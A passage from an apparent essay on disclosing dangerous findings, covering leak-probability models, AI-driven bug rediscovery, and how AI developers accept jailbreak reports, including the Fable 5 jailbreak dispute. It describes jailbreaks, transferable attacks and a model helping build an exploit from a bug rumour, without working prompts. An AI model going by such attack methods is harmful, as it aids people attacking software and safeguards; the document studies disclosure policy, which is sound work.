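Only nine countries have nuclear weapons more than eighty years after the first test, and no terrorist group is known to have built one. Secrecy alone seems unlikely to explain this limited spread, because much of the basic science has been public for decades. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists without weapons experience to design a bomb from open sources, and its experts judged the design credible, although the physicists had no nuclear material to build it with.

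A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either normally takes a large, expensive plant that inspectors or satellites may notice. Governments can also count, guard and destroy this material, but they cannot recall a published idea. Between 1993 and 2013, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its weapons programme into fuel for American power stations, under a deal discussed in Columbia University's *Steve Fetter Oral History*.

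The atomic scientists who campaigned against secrecy after 1945 said there was "no secret to be kept", and that secrecy could at best slow a rival slightly. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Fuchs's information probably saved the Soviets a year or two, but they also had to find enough uranium and build the plants to process it.

Those campaigners underestimated the secret of how to make the material. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer working in the Netherlands, took designs for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. The designs helped Pakistan build a bomb, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. According to Quist, the American nuclear programmes still significantly classified by the end of 1972 were weapons, naval propulsion and isotope separation, which includes enrichment.

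Control of materials therefore probably explains more of the record than control of information does, especially for terrorists. Secrecy helped most where it hid how to obtain the materials. Politics matters too. Germany and Japan could almost certainly have built bombs, but they signed a treaty promising not to and rely on American protection.

Most sensitive findings have no equivalent of enriched uranium. DNA comes fairly close when orders for it are screened, because a virus's sequence is much less useful to someone who cannot obtain the DNA. But an attacker who has Ines's exploit needs only a computer and a way into the hospital's network.

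## Why shared secrets leak

The sharing rule that Ines's sixty listeners agree to affects how likely her infusion-pump exploit is to leak. Other causes of leaks exist under every rule, and the simplest is the number of people who know about the exploit.

### Holders and days

Suppose each holder of a secret independently has the same small chance, p, of leaking it on any given day. The chance that one holder gets through one day without leaking it is 1 − p. For n holders to keep the secret for t days, this must happen n × t times, so the secret survives with probability (1 − p)^(nt).

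Take p = 1/2000, which means that a typical holder would leak about once in five and a half years. The chance of survival is then:

| Holders | After 30 days | After 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86% | 64% |
| 40 | 55% | 17% |
| 60 | 41% | 7% |

These figures are only illustrative. Nobody has measured p, and it surely differs between a hacker conference and a weapons laboratory.

Holders and days count equally in the formula, so forty people keeping a secret for 30 days are as risky as ten people keeping it for 120. An organiser who cannot shorten the list of holders can shorten the wait instead. If Ines briefs the sixty only a week before publication, when the patch is nearly ready, the secret has an 81% chance of not leaking.

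The formula's weakest assumption is that holders act independently. Forty people who use the same mail server may all lose the secret in one break-in. If they all leak together or not at all, the secret is as safe with forty holders as with one, and it survives 30 days with probability 98.5%. In that case the formula overstates the risk, but it can also understate it. Holders tell colleagues, so n grows without anyone counting, and p probably rises once rumours start, because staying quiet then seems to achieve less.

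Holders also differ a great deal in how likely they are to leak. Suppose 39 of the forty are very careful, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance of leaking per day, and the last is a gossip with a 1 in 50 chance. The chance that the secret lasts 30 days is then 51%, about the same as with forty typical holders. Leaving out the gossip raises this to 94%, while leaving out anyone else barely changes it, but organisers seldom know who the gossip is. Kaminsky's DNS flaw stayed secret among engineers at many companies for months, then got out through a firm he had briefed for a different reason.

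### Secrets that nobody hears about

A researcher estimating p would have to count kept secrets as well as leaked ones. Leaks make the news, but a kept secret usually leaves no public record, so a collection of famous cases makes sharing look riskier. The collection also omits thefts that never became public, which makes sharing look safer, and nobody knows which error is larger.

For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) of RAND, an American research institute, obtained rare data on more than 200 exploits that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. No patch existed when the group found the underlying flaws, and more than half of the flaws were still publicly unknown in March 2016. Ablon and Bogart estimated that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average before outsiders discover and disclose the flaw, though a quarter last no more than about a year and a half.

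So some people can keep this kind of secret for years. But they were professionals whose exploits would lose much of their value if anyone talked, so they had a stronger reason to stay quiet than most conference audiences do. Others may also have known about the "publicly unknown" exploits. A foreign intelligence agency, for example, could have had the same ones and kept equally quiet.

### The most optimistic holder decides

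Some people leak because they think it will do good. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the hypothetical example of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publication is too dangerous. One disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

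The *unilateralist's curse* is the problem that a group will act too often if any one member can act alone, even when every member cares only about the common good.

In their model, releasing a finding has a true value V, which is negative if the release does more harm than good. Nobody knows V, so each holder estimates it with a random error and releases the finding if the estimate is above zero. Let q be the probability that one holder's error is large enough to make a harmful release look good. The probability that at least one of N holders releases a harmful finding is then 1 − (1 − q)^N. This is one minus the survival formula, with errors of judgement in place of daily slips.

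Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and V is −1, so the harm is about as large as a typical error. Each holder has a 16% chance of wrongly deciding to release the finding. With four holders, the chance that at least one releases it is about 50%, and with Ines's sixty it is practically certain. If V is −3, the chance with sixty holders is only about 8%. The curse is therefore worst for findings whose danger is debatable, such as a flaw that may not be practical to exploit.

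Adding sensible people to the group does not help. Whether a secret leaks depends on the member with the highest estimate of the value of disclosing it, and in a larger group that estimate tends to be further from the truth. This happens even though the average of many independent estimates is often very good.

People who agree to keep a secret can also change their minds. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised in 1939 that uranium might make an enormously powerful explosion, and resolved to tell no one. When war broke out, he concluded that Germany was probably working on a bomb and told his colleagues. Ines's listeners may all agree at the meeting to stay silent, but each will face the decision again if a patient dies or the manufacturer misses a deadline.

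Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. Holders can discuss their reasons, although this is awkward if the discussion spreads dangerous information. They can require a higher estimate before acting. In a version of the model where V is as likely to be positive as negative, each of four holders should act only if their estimate is above 1, rather than above zero. Or they can vote and accept the result even if they disagree. Ines could ask her listeners to agree in advance that only a majority can bring the publication date forward. Such a rule would have given Chainguard and the PHP Foundation a way to settle their dispute before anyone published.

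One objection is that whistleblowers also act alone. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and would probably have lost a vote among the officials who had access to them. Bostrom and colleagues admit that history does not clearly favour their principle, but they reply that people may remember the successes of acting alone better than the failures, and that the vote could include outsiders whom the decision affects. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses their admission against them.

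The second reply works well for Ines's exploit. Patients would be very unlikely to vote to publish it before a patch exists, but they might well vote to reveal that the manufacturer had ignored the flaw for a year. A whistleblower could reveal that without explaining how the attack works.

### Someone else finds it

Even if everyone who knows a secret stays silent, someone else can discover it independently. Two 2017 studies estimated how often software flaws are rediscovered, and their results differed widely.

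Ablon and Bogart found that outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.8% of the private group's flaws in a typical year, and under 1% in a typical 90 days. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined 2,679 flaws, nearly all of them serious, and found that 12.7% had been reported by at least two parties. The rate was 10.8% for Google's Chrome browser and 21.9% for its Android phone software. Within three months, the Chrome and Android rates had already reached 9.5% and 20.2%, so someone planning a ninety-day embargo would draw very different conclusions from the two studies.

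The two counts differ mainly because they measure different things. The private group kept flaws that made good exploits, and these may be harder to find than the average flaw. Its researchers may also have searched differently from the people who report flaws to vendors, since many of those people use automated tools. Herr and colleagues counted any two parties who reported the same flaw, even if both had used the same tool.

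Both studies have weaknesses. The RAND sample was small, and outsiders cannot check it because the data are secret. The first version of the other study counted some duplicates generated by Google's testing system, and the corrected rates for Chrome and Firefox were about three percentage points lower. Even the corrected figures may be too low, since criminals do not report what they find and most other people stop reporting a flaw once there is a patch. But the figures may also include some discoveries that were not independent, because researchers follow each other's work.

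Rediscovery adds a risk to the survival formula that doesn't depend on the number of holders. The rediscovery rate for Android flaws was 13.9% after one month. If Ines's flaw were equally easy to find, the probability of it staying secret for 30 days with ten holders would be 74% instead of 86%. Her actual risk in 2017 was probably lower, because fewer people look for flaws in infusion pumps than in phones.

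AI has since made rediscovery much more common, at least in software whose code anyone can read. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for Linux, described the change in a comment reposted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Reports had risen from two or three a week about two years earlier to between five and ten a day, and most were correct. Every day, there were now duplicate reports from different people who had found the same flaw, which Tarreau said had "never happened before".

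The Linux kernel documentation's *security bugs* page now tells people to treat any flaw they found with AI as already public, because several researchers tend to find such flaws at once, often on the same day. It still asks them not to publish a working demonstration. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote in May 2026 that if you found a bug with AI, "the chances are somebody else found it too" (quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* (2026)).

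Tarreau and Torvalds gave no percentage to compare with the 2017 figures. Linux is also close to the worst case, because many people point the same few models at the same public code. Controlled tests have had more mixed results. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) took six flaws linked to Anthropic's Claude Mythos model and gave three other models three attempts at each. GPT-5.5 found the right flaw in 5 of its 18 attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 in one and Kimi K2 in none.

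A low success rate does not protect a secret for long if attempts are cheap. GPT-5.5's 18 attempts cost about $61 in total, and developers have released stronger models since. *HoF-Bench* (2026) found that models below the top tier could rediscover most of the AI-found flaws it tested, though never all in a single run. Repeated runs helped, and so did combining models, because different models missed different flaws. However, the test supplied the files that contained the flaws, which saved the models much of the search.

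### When a hint is enough

In practice an attacker may not have to search everything, because people who keep the details secret often reveal roughly where to look.

Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge, helps maintain cohttp, a web library for the OCaml programming language. In August 2026 he received a private report of a flaw in it. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026) describes asking AI models to look for the same general kind of problem in the affected code. Claude refused for security reasons, but DeepSeek V4 Pro found several related flaws. His agent then built a working exploit in under a minute.

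He next posted a proposed fix publicly so other programmers could check it. About ten minutes later, somebody began probing his website for the flaw. He concluded that automated programs were watching for new fixes. That is plausible, but automated scanners try this general kind of attack on websites all the time, so the timing could be a coincidence. His experiment is better evidence because he knows what information the model had.

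An earlier experiment measured how much a description helps an attacker. In 2024, Fang and colleagues gave an agent based on GPT-4 15 known flaws. Madhavapeddy reports that it exploited 87% of them (13 flaws) when it had the public description of each flaw, and 7% (one flaw) when it did not. The sample was small, and a published description contains much more than a rumour or the title of a talk. GPT-4 is also long out of date. Newer models would probably do better in both conditions, so a hint may now matter less to whether an attacker succeeds and more to how quickly.

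A fix for one flaw can also lead people to others. *X.js* (2026), a study of packages for the programming system Node.js, found that almost half of the year's security advisories concerned a kind of flaw that the same package had already patched. The share was at most 10% in each year up to 2024. Among AI agents and tools, the next advisory typically came 11 days after the last. This could be because researchers use AI to search near the previous fix, or because programmers use AI to write code that repeats the mistake.

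Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, reports Willison's conclusion that such fast discovery seems incompatible with how open-source projects now run embargoes. Madhavapeddy had posted the cohttp fix in public, so that case supports a narrower conclusion, that it is dangerous to repair a secret flaw in the open. The Linux developers found the same with Meltdown. The PHP developers kept their exploit out of general circulation for ten weeks, although many companies knew about it.

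Hints are hard to forbid, because a listener who obeys every rule may still give one by asking an odd question on a mailing list or suddenly disconnecting one brand of pump. Ines has one advantage over Madhavapeddy, since the pump's code is not public. An attacker who hears a rumour about the pump would first have to get the software, perhaps by buying a second-hand pump as she did.

Hints are less dangerous in biology than in computer security, because acting on them takes a laboratory and the skill to use it. Even so, other virologists learned from Fouchier's talk in Malta that an airborne H5N1 was worth attempting.

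### Rewards and penalties

People who hold a secret also have personal reasons to reveal it. Bostrom and colleagues note that scientists win prizes and honours for being first, and suspect that this has weakened the old pressure on them to conform. Security firms similarly win customers by being first. Money can be an even stronger temptation because, according to Herr and colleagues, criminals and other malicious buyers will almost always pay more for a flaw than the vendor will.

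Rediscovery makes these temptations worse. It threatens a researcher's credit, and someone selling an exploit has to sell it before it becomes worthless.

The best remedy for the credit problem is to guarantee researchers credit for their findings. The physicists' plan of 1939 and Breit's committee both did this by recording when each paper arrived. Under an embargo, the announcement can name every independent finder, and all of them can publish at the same hour. This doesn't solve the problem of buyers, but it removes an honest researcher's main reason to hurry.

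How well a penalty deters leaks depends on its size and the chance of getting caught. Suppose one of Ines's listeners would lose a contract worth $50,000 for leaking her exploit, but the organisers could trace only one leak in fifty. The average loss from leaking is then $1,000, and a criminal could easily offer more. Doubling the penalty would have the same effect as tracing twice as many leaks, but in a large group, improving tracing may be harder than raising the penalty.

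Some people will leak whatever the penalty. Klaus Fuchs, for example, spied because he believed in the Soviet cause.

Penalties are also a poor response to accidental leaks, such as Matasano's post about the DNS flaw or Calif's video of its PHP attack. They may encourage people to be more careful, but they also give a firm a reason to delete the evidence and hope nobody noticed. The others who hold the secret need to hear about a mistake immediately so they can publish the patch early. There is little good evidence on how well penalties for leaking work, but it makes sense to expel a member who leaks deliberately and keep one who reports an accident within the hour.

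## Where AI researchers can report jailbreaks and dangerous capabilities today

Ines knows whom to tell about the infusion pump, because one company makes it and can write the patch. Suppose another researcher, Leila, finds a universal jailbreak that works on chatbots from four companies and could help someone make a chemical weapon. She wants to tell all four, give them time to fix it, and then publish an account of her work. In 2026 only a few companies would let her do even part of this.

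### What companies' policies accept

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), a study for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, examined 264 companies that build AI products, drawn from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm. The researchers searched each company's website, the main bug bounty platforms and the wider web for instructions on reporting flaws. A *bug bounty* is a programme that pays outsiders for such reports.

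The study found no reporting channel at 96 of the companies, or 36%. About 40% ran a bug bounty, and the rest took reports without paying or gave only a contact address. Only 48 companies mentioned AI-related flaws, and 11 mentioned jailbreaks. Of those, three accepted jailbreak reports and eight refused them.

Companies were much more willing to accept reports of AI flaws that resemble ordinary software flaws. For example, all nine policies that mentioned using an AI system to access data without permission accepted reports of it.

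The figures describe policies from August 2025 or earlier, and some companies have changed theirs since. Companies may also fix problems that their policies don't mention, as Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, had done with AI-related flaws. The study could not cover private programmes, which OpenAI and Anthropic use for some of the most dangerous jailbreaks.

### Anthropic and OpenAI

In August 2026, Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave reviewed the largest AI developers' reporting channels and concluded that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report a jailbreak (*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, 2026). Barton-Cooper works at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers before release.

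OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounties for jailbreaks that could help someone make biological or similar weapons. OpenAI (2026) pays $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats its biosafety challenge, which is a fixed test. Leila would have to apply with her name, affiliation and experience, and sign an NDA if accepted. In an earlier version of the programme, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), the NDA covers every prompt, answer, finding and message. Participants in Anthropic's programme may not disclose jailbreaks without the company's express consent, even after it has fixed them.

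Anthropic treats jailbreaks for cyberattacks differently. After the US government forced its Fable 5 model offline in June 2026, the company opened a channel where anyone can report a cyber jailbreak of that model without signing an NDA. Anthropic does not pay people who report one. They may tell other affected developers, and may publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this difference reflects outside pressure on Anthropic rather than the severity of the risk. Severity may still explain part of it, because if a leaked jailbreak helps someone make a biological weapon, no software patch can protect people from that weapon.

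Anthropic asks people to report other jailbreaks by email, with enough detail to repeat the problem. The May 2026 rules of its main bug bounty exclude jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) invites jailbreak reports but excludes adversarial testing of models from its scope. The policy includes a safe harbour, but it is unclear whether this covers the excluded testing.

### Google, Meta and SpaceXAI

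Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting flaws, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Piao and colleagues quote Google's argument that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session", and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. Google also argues that such problems need long-term work by people from several disciplines, so it prefers to collect reports through feedback tools in its products.

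The first reason makes sense in ordinary computer security, where someone who breaks only their own account harms nobody else. It does not apply to Leila's jailbreak, because a chemical weapon would harm people who had never used the chatbot. The second reason is probably true, and Anthropic also suspects that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. But a developer can block one reported technique without solving the whole problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

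They also tried Google's feedback tools. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and mark it as unsafe, but Google sends no acknowledgement. A user can also submit a legal complaint, but Google warns on the form that it may take no action. Both tools deal with a particular answer, and neither lets the user explain the method that produced it.

SpaceXAI's bug bounty directs reports of problems with its models to a safety email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to that address, with screenshots of very harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply. The company may have acted on the report without saying so, but a researcher who gets only an automated reply cannot tell whether it did and has no agreed date for publishing.

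Fear of lawsuits might explain some of this silence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer's records of its models' dangers could help people sue it for negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have no direct evidence that this was xAI's reason, and an overstretched safety team could also explain it.

The main options in August 2026 were:

| Developer and channel | What it accepts | NDA | Whether the finder may publish |
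|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyber programme | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | No | Yes, after agreeing the timing |
| Anthropic, weapons bounty | Jailbreaks that help with biological and similar weapons | Yes | Only with consent |
| OpenAI, biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks that defeat its biosafety challenge | Yes | Only with consent |
| Google, feedback tools | Complaints about particular answers | No | No agreed procedure |
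| SpaceXAI, safety email | Problems with its models | No | No agreed procedure |

### What the NDAs prevent

An embargo would end after giving developers time to block Leila's jailbreak. These NDAs have no end date, so they can also keep the public from learning how often a company's safeguards fail or how long the company takes to repair them.

The NDAs may also prevent Leila from warning the other three companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider the wording legally ambiguous on this point. If she reported first to OpenAI, it might fix its own model while the other three remained vulnerable. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asked Barton-Cooper and Gleave why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

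Many people who find jailbreaks publish them on X instead. Nobody has counted how many do so because of the NDAs, and some surely want the attention. But if the NDAs deter even a few careful researchers, the companies lose reports from the people most likely to keep quiet until a fix is ready.

The developer also decides how serious a report is, often using unpublished criteria. Gleave's organisation has contacts at several developers and says that they listen but dispute the severity of its findings, set their own timetables for fixes and do not guarantee action.

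Dangerous-capability findings fit these programmes even less well. Suppose Leila discovers that a model gives real help with a cyberattack when she simply asks. She has not bypassed a safeguard, so she has no jailbreak to submit to a bounty. She could write to a general safety address or approach a government institute, but neither would give her an agreed procedure for what happens next.

### Claude Fable 5, June 2026

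On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 with unusually strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The company gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive work. Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a jailbreak of Fable 5.

Accounts differ on whom Amazon told and when. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites people familiar with Amazon who said it promptly notified Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day.

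According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon instead called officials that evening to share its report, and at least five other companies called too. The Miami Herald (2026) wrote that Amazon's engineers gave the report to the Commerce Department on 12 June. Amazon has not cleared up the discrepancy. Its spokesperson said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private.

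On 12 June officials pressed Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes and offered no details of the threat. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

The order used export controls, the same kind of law that Pentagon officials had invoked at the San Diego optics conference in 1982. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model, even inside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that night.

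#### The two sides' accounts

David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the administration had found the jailbreak, and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. In a post that appears in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), Sacks said that Amodei refused and that the government acted reluctantly. Someone familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness".

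In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official responsible for export controls, told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler would neither confirm nor deny Jassy's role. Kessler also said that other departments had not reviewed the order, and that the law did not require them to.

Anthropic maintained that the jailbreak was minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) accepts that Amazon's researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. But Anthropic tested other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. Moussouris, who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line"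 with it.

The public evidence favours Anthropic on the jailbreak itself. If much weaker models could do the same work, removing Fable 5 took little away from attackers. However, Anthropic ran the tests and chose to show Moussouris the report, and Kessler did not tell Congress what the government's evaluation found.

Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, agreed that both the original and the improved safeguards were extraordinarily strong. That assessment is hard to reconcile with an emergency shutdown. One possible explanation is that officials, according to the news site Semafor, suspected that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence they had, and Anthropic said that the White House had never raised this suspicion.

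#### How it ended

Anthropic trained a new *classifier*, an automated filter that checks requests and answers. The company says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also wrongly blocks harmless programming requests more often. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. The department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

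In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the government can restore the controls if Anthropic breaks these promises or circumstances change.

Officials had already seen outside testers find weaknesses in Fable 5 without any such crisis. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that the UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak of the model within hours, and that Anthropic described the jailbreak in the document released with the model. The institute had an arrangement with Anthropic to test the model and report its findings. Amazon's finding, however, reached senior politicians before anyone had agreed how serious it was.

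### Scoring a jailbreak

In July Anthropic published a draft scale for settling such disagreements, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
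- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The combined scores give one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors may raise the level, for example if the developer cannot fix the problem quickly, but may not lower it.

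A jailbreak with no capability gain is CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in very widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that enabled a model to find Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, would have scored highly for capability gain. The same jailbreak would be CJS-0 today because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell.

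If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's jailbreak would also have scored little or nothing for capability gain. With a shared scale, the two sides would at least have had something specific to argue about on 12 June.

Comparing a jailbreak with other available tools is sensible, but if one developer releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of every other model become less severe on this scale, since attackers could use that model instead. Each developer could then correctly say that its own jailbreaks add little, even as attackers get increasing help overall.

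Another problem is that a technique scores zero for discoverability if a trusted researcher keeps it confidential. Leila's discretion could therefore lower the rating of her own report and make a fix seem less urgent, whereas publishing would raise the rating. The rating describes the danger fairly, but it rewards the wrong behaviour if developers use it to decide which reports to deal with first.

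Developers may also be tempted to score their own models' jailbreaks leniently. The scale covers only cyberattacks, so it could not grade Leila's jailbreak for chemical weapons.

### Sharing between developers

Leila would not need to contact all four companies if the first one passed her report on. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has arranged an agreement that lets them share information about jailbreaks and ways to stop them.

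Outsiders do not know how much the companies use the agreement, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish that information. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models might have the same weakness. Confidential sharing would leave little evidence, so the agreement may be working better than it appears. But Leila cannot count on the agreement, and a company outside the Forum might hear nothing.

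### Government institutes

CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute test new models by arrangement with developers, often before release. CAISI also leads a taskforce on national security risks from AI, which included more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST, CAISI's parent body. Both institutes are well placed to judge findings about dangerous capabilities because they have experts and, in some cases, access to models that the public cannot use.

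That does not mean they take reports from the public. In June 2026 CNAS urged the US government to create a standing process for receiving jailbreak reports, reproducing them and judging their severity. The government had no such process during the Fable 5 dispute. A presidential order of 2 June provides for a government clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has promised to take part. It is not obvious that the clearinghouse would handle a jailbreak that gets a model to help with chemical weapons.

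In 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute and National Cyber Security Centre encouraged developers to run their own programmes and welcomed the bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They warned that sorting through reports can take a lot of work, and advised companies to deal with known weaknesses before inviting outsiders. They left open how to handle an attack that works on several companies' models, the problem Leila faces.

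### One report, many recipients

FLARE-AI is meant to solve that problem with a single form. Longpre and colleagues first compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

Their open-source tool came out in July 2026. Leila would answer a few screening questions, fill in at least six required fields and choose who should receive the report. The tool can send the report to several developers at once, and to AI incident databases and CERT/CC. It does not accept reports involving child sexual abuse material and directs people to the appropriate authorities instead, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime.

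The route to CERT/CC may be the most useful part, because CERT/CC already coordinates the disclosure of software flaws and does not belong to any developer. It could approach a company that has no programme for jailbreaks, although the company could still ignore it.

If Leila ticked every relevant box, dozens of people might also be able to read a working jailbreak before any developer had blocked it. Longpre and colleagues recognise that collections of unfixed flaws attract attackers, and their tool does not store reports by default, but it cannot control what recipients do with their copies. Leila would do better to send the full report only to the four developers and CERT/CC, and to wait for a fix before telling the databases.

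Security researchers tried early versions of the form with real flaws they had found, and Longpre and colleagues revised the questions that confused them. The team has not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes. Its usefulness depends largely on whether developers answer the reports it sends, and one of Leila's four companies might still send her only an automated reply.

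## How AI safety researchers should share what they find

If Leila had found an ordinary software flaw, she would know what to do: tell the vendor, wait for a patch and then publish. Many people who want better rules for AI would start from that practice. The argument for copying it has four premises:

- Someone can fix the flaw in a reasonable time.
- The fix reaches everyone the flaw puts at risk.
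- One party is responsible for the flaw, so the finder knows whom to tell.
- Once the fix is out, publication helps defenders more than attackers.

All four are roughly true of Ines's infusion pump. In AI, each is true of some findings and false of others.

### Fixes that mostly work

When the pump's manufacturer releases a patch, Ines can run her exploit again and see that it fails. A fix for a jailbreak is seldom this easy to confirm, because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose a new filter blocks 99% of attempts to use Leila's jailbreak, and someone tries it 100 times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The developer can suspend accounts that keep triggering the filter, but an attacker can open new ones.

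Blocking one jailbreak also leaves the others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, already-public techniques. They still think developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, so Leila's report is worth sending, but it will not make the models safe.

Dangerous capabilities fit this premise worst, because the model has no fault to correct. If a model is good at finding flaws in hospital software, the developer can train it to refuse such requests or limit who may use it, but that also takes a useful tool away from the people who patch that software. The best response may be something other than changing the model, such as patching the hospitals' systems first, so the people who most need to hear about a capability may have no connection with the developer.

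Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that people who test AI systems should borrow more from cybersecurity. But they concede that its practices may not carry over, partly because AI systems behave probabilistically.

### Models that nobody can recall

A chatbot that runs on its developer's servers is easier to fix than most software. The developer installs a new filter once, and every user gets it immediately. PHP's developers, by contrast, had to wait for website owners to install the patch.

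An *open-weight* model is much harder to fix. Its developer lets anyone download its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and run the model on their own computer. The developer can improve the next version but cannot change the copies people already have. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors, describes the spread of risks from released weights as irreversible and notes that safeguards on such models are relatively easy to remove.

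They also estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability, so defenders have roughly that long to prepare. If Leila finds a dangerous capability in a leading closed model today, anyone may be able to download a model with the same capability within a year.

Publishing a jailbreak for an open-weight model usually adds less danger than one might expect, because a determined person can remove the model's safeguards or download a copy without them. The greater danger is that the jailbreak also works on stronger, closed models.

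### Flaws with several owners

Jailbreaks can carry over between models. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues developed an automated attack on open-weight models and found that it also worked on closed chatbots, whose weights they had never seen. It often succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-3.5, but only about 2% of the time against Anthropic's Claude 2. Without testing the attack on each company's model, the researchers could not have known which companies to warn.

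Ordinary software has shared flaws too. The DNS flaw that Kaminsky found affected many vendors, who released their patches on the same day. But all of them could write a patch and were willing to talk to him. Leila may be dealing with one developer that fixes the problem in a week, another that cannot fix the copies of its model that people have already downloaded, and a third that sends only an automated reply.

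Majumdar and colleagues repeat a proposal from Longpre and colleagues for centres that would send reports of flaws to subscribers. Meta, for example, would subscribe to reports tagged with the name of its Llama 3.3 model, and a government agency to those tagged as a cybersecurity risk. This would be a good way to spread news of flaws that developers have already fixed, but every extra subscriber increases the risk that an unfixed flaw will leak.

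AI developers have an advantage over Kaminsky's vendors and the PHP team because outsiders cannot inspect a filter on a company's servers. Installing the filter early therefore doesn't reveal the flaw the way Chainguard's early PHP release could have, though an attacker might still notice that a particular jailbreak has stopped working.

### Who gains from publication

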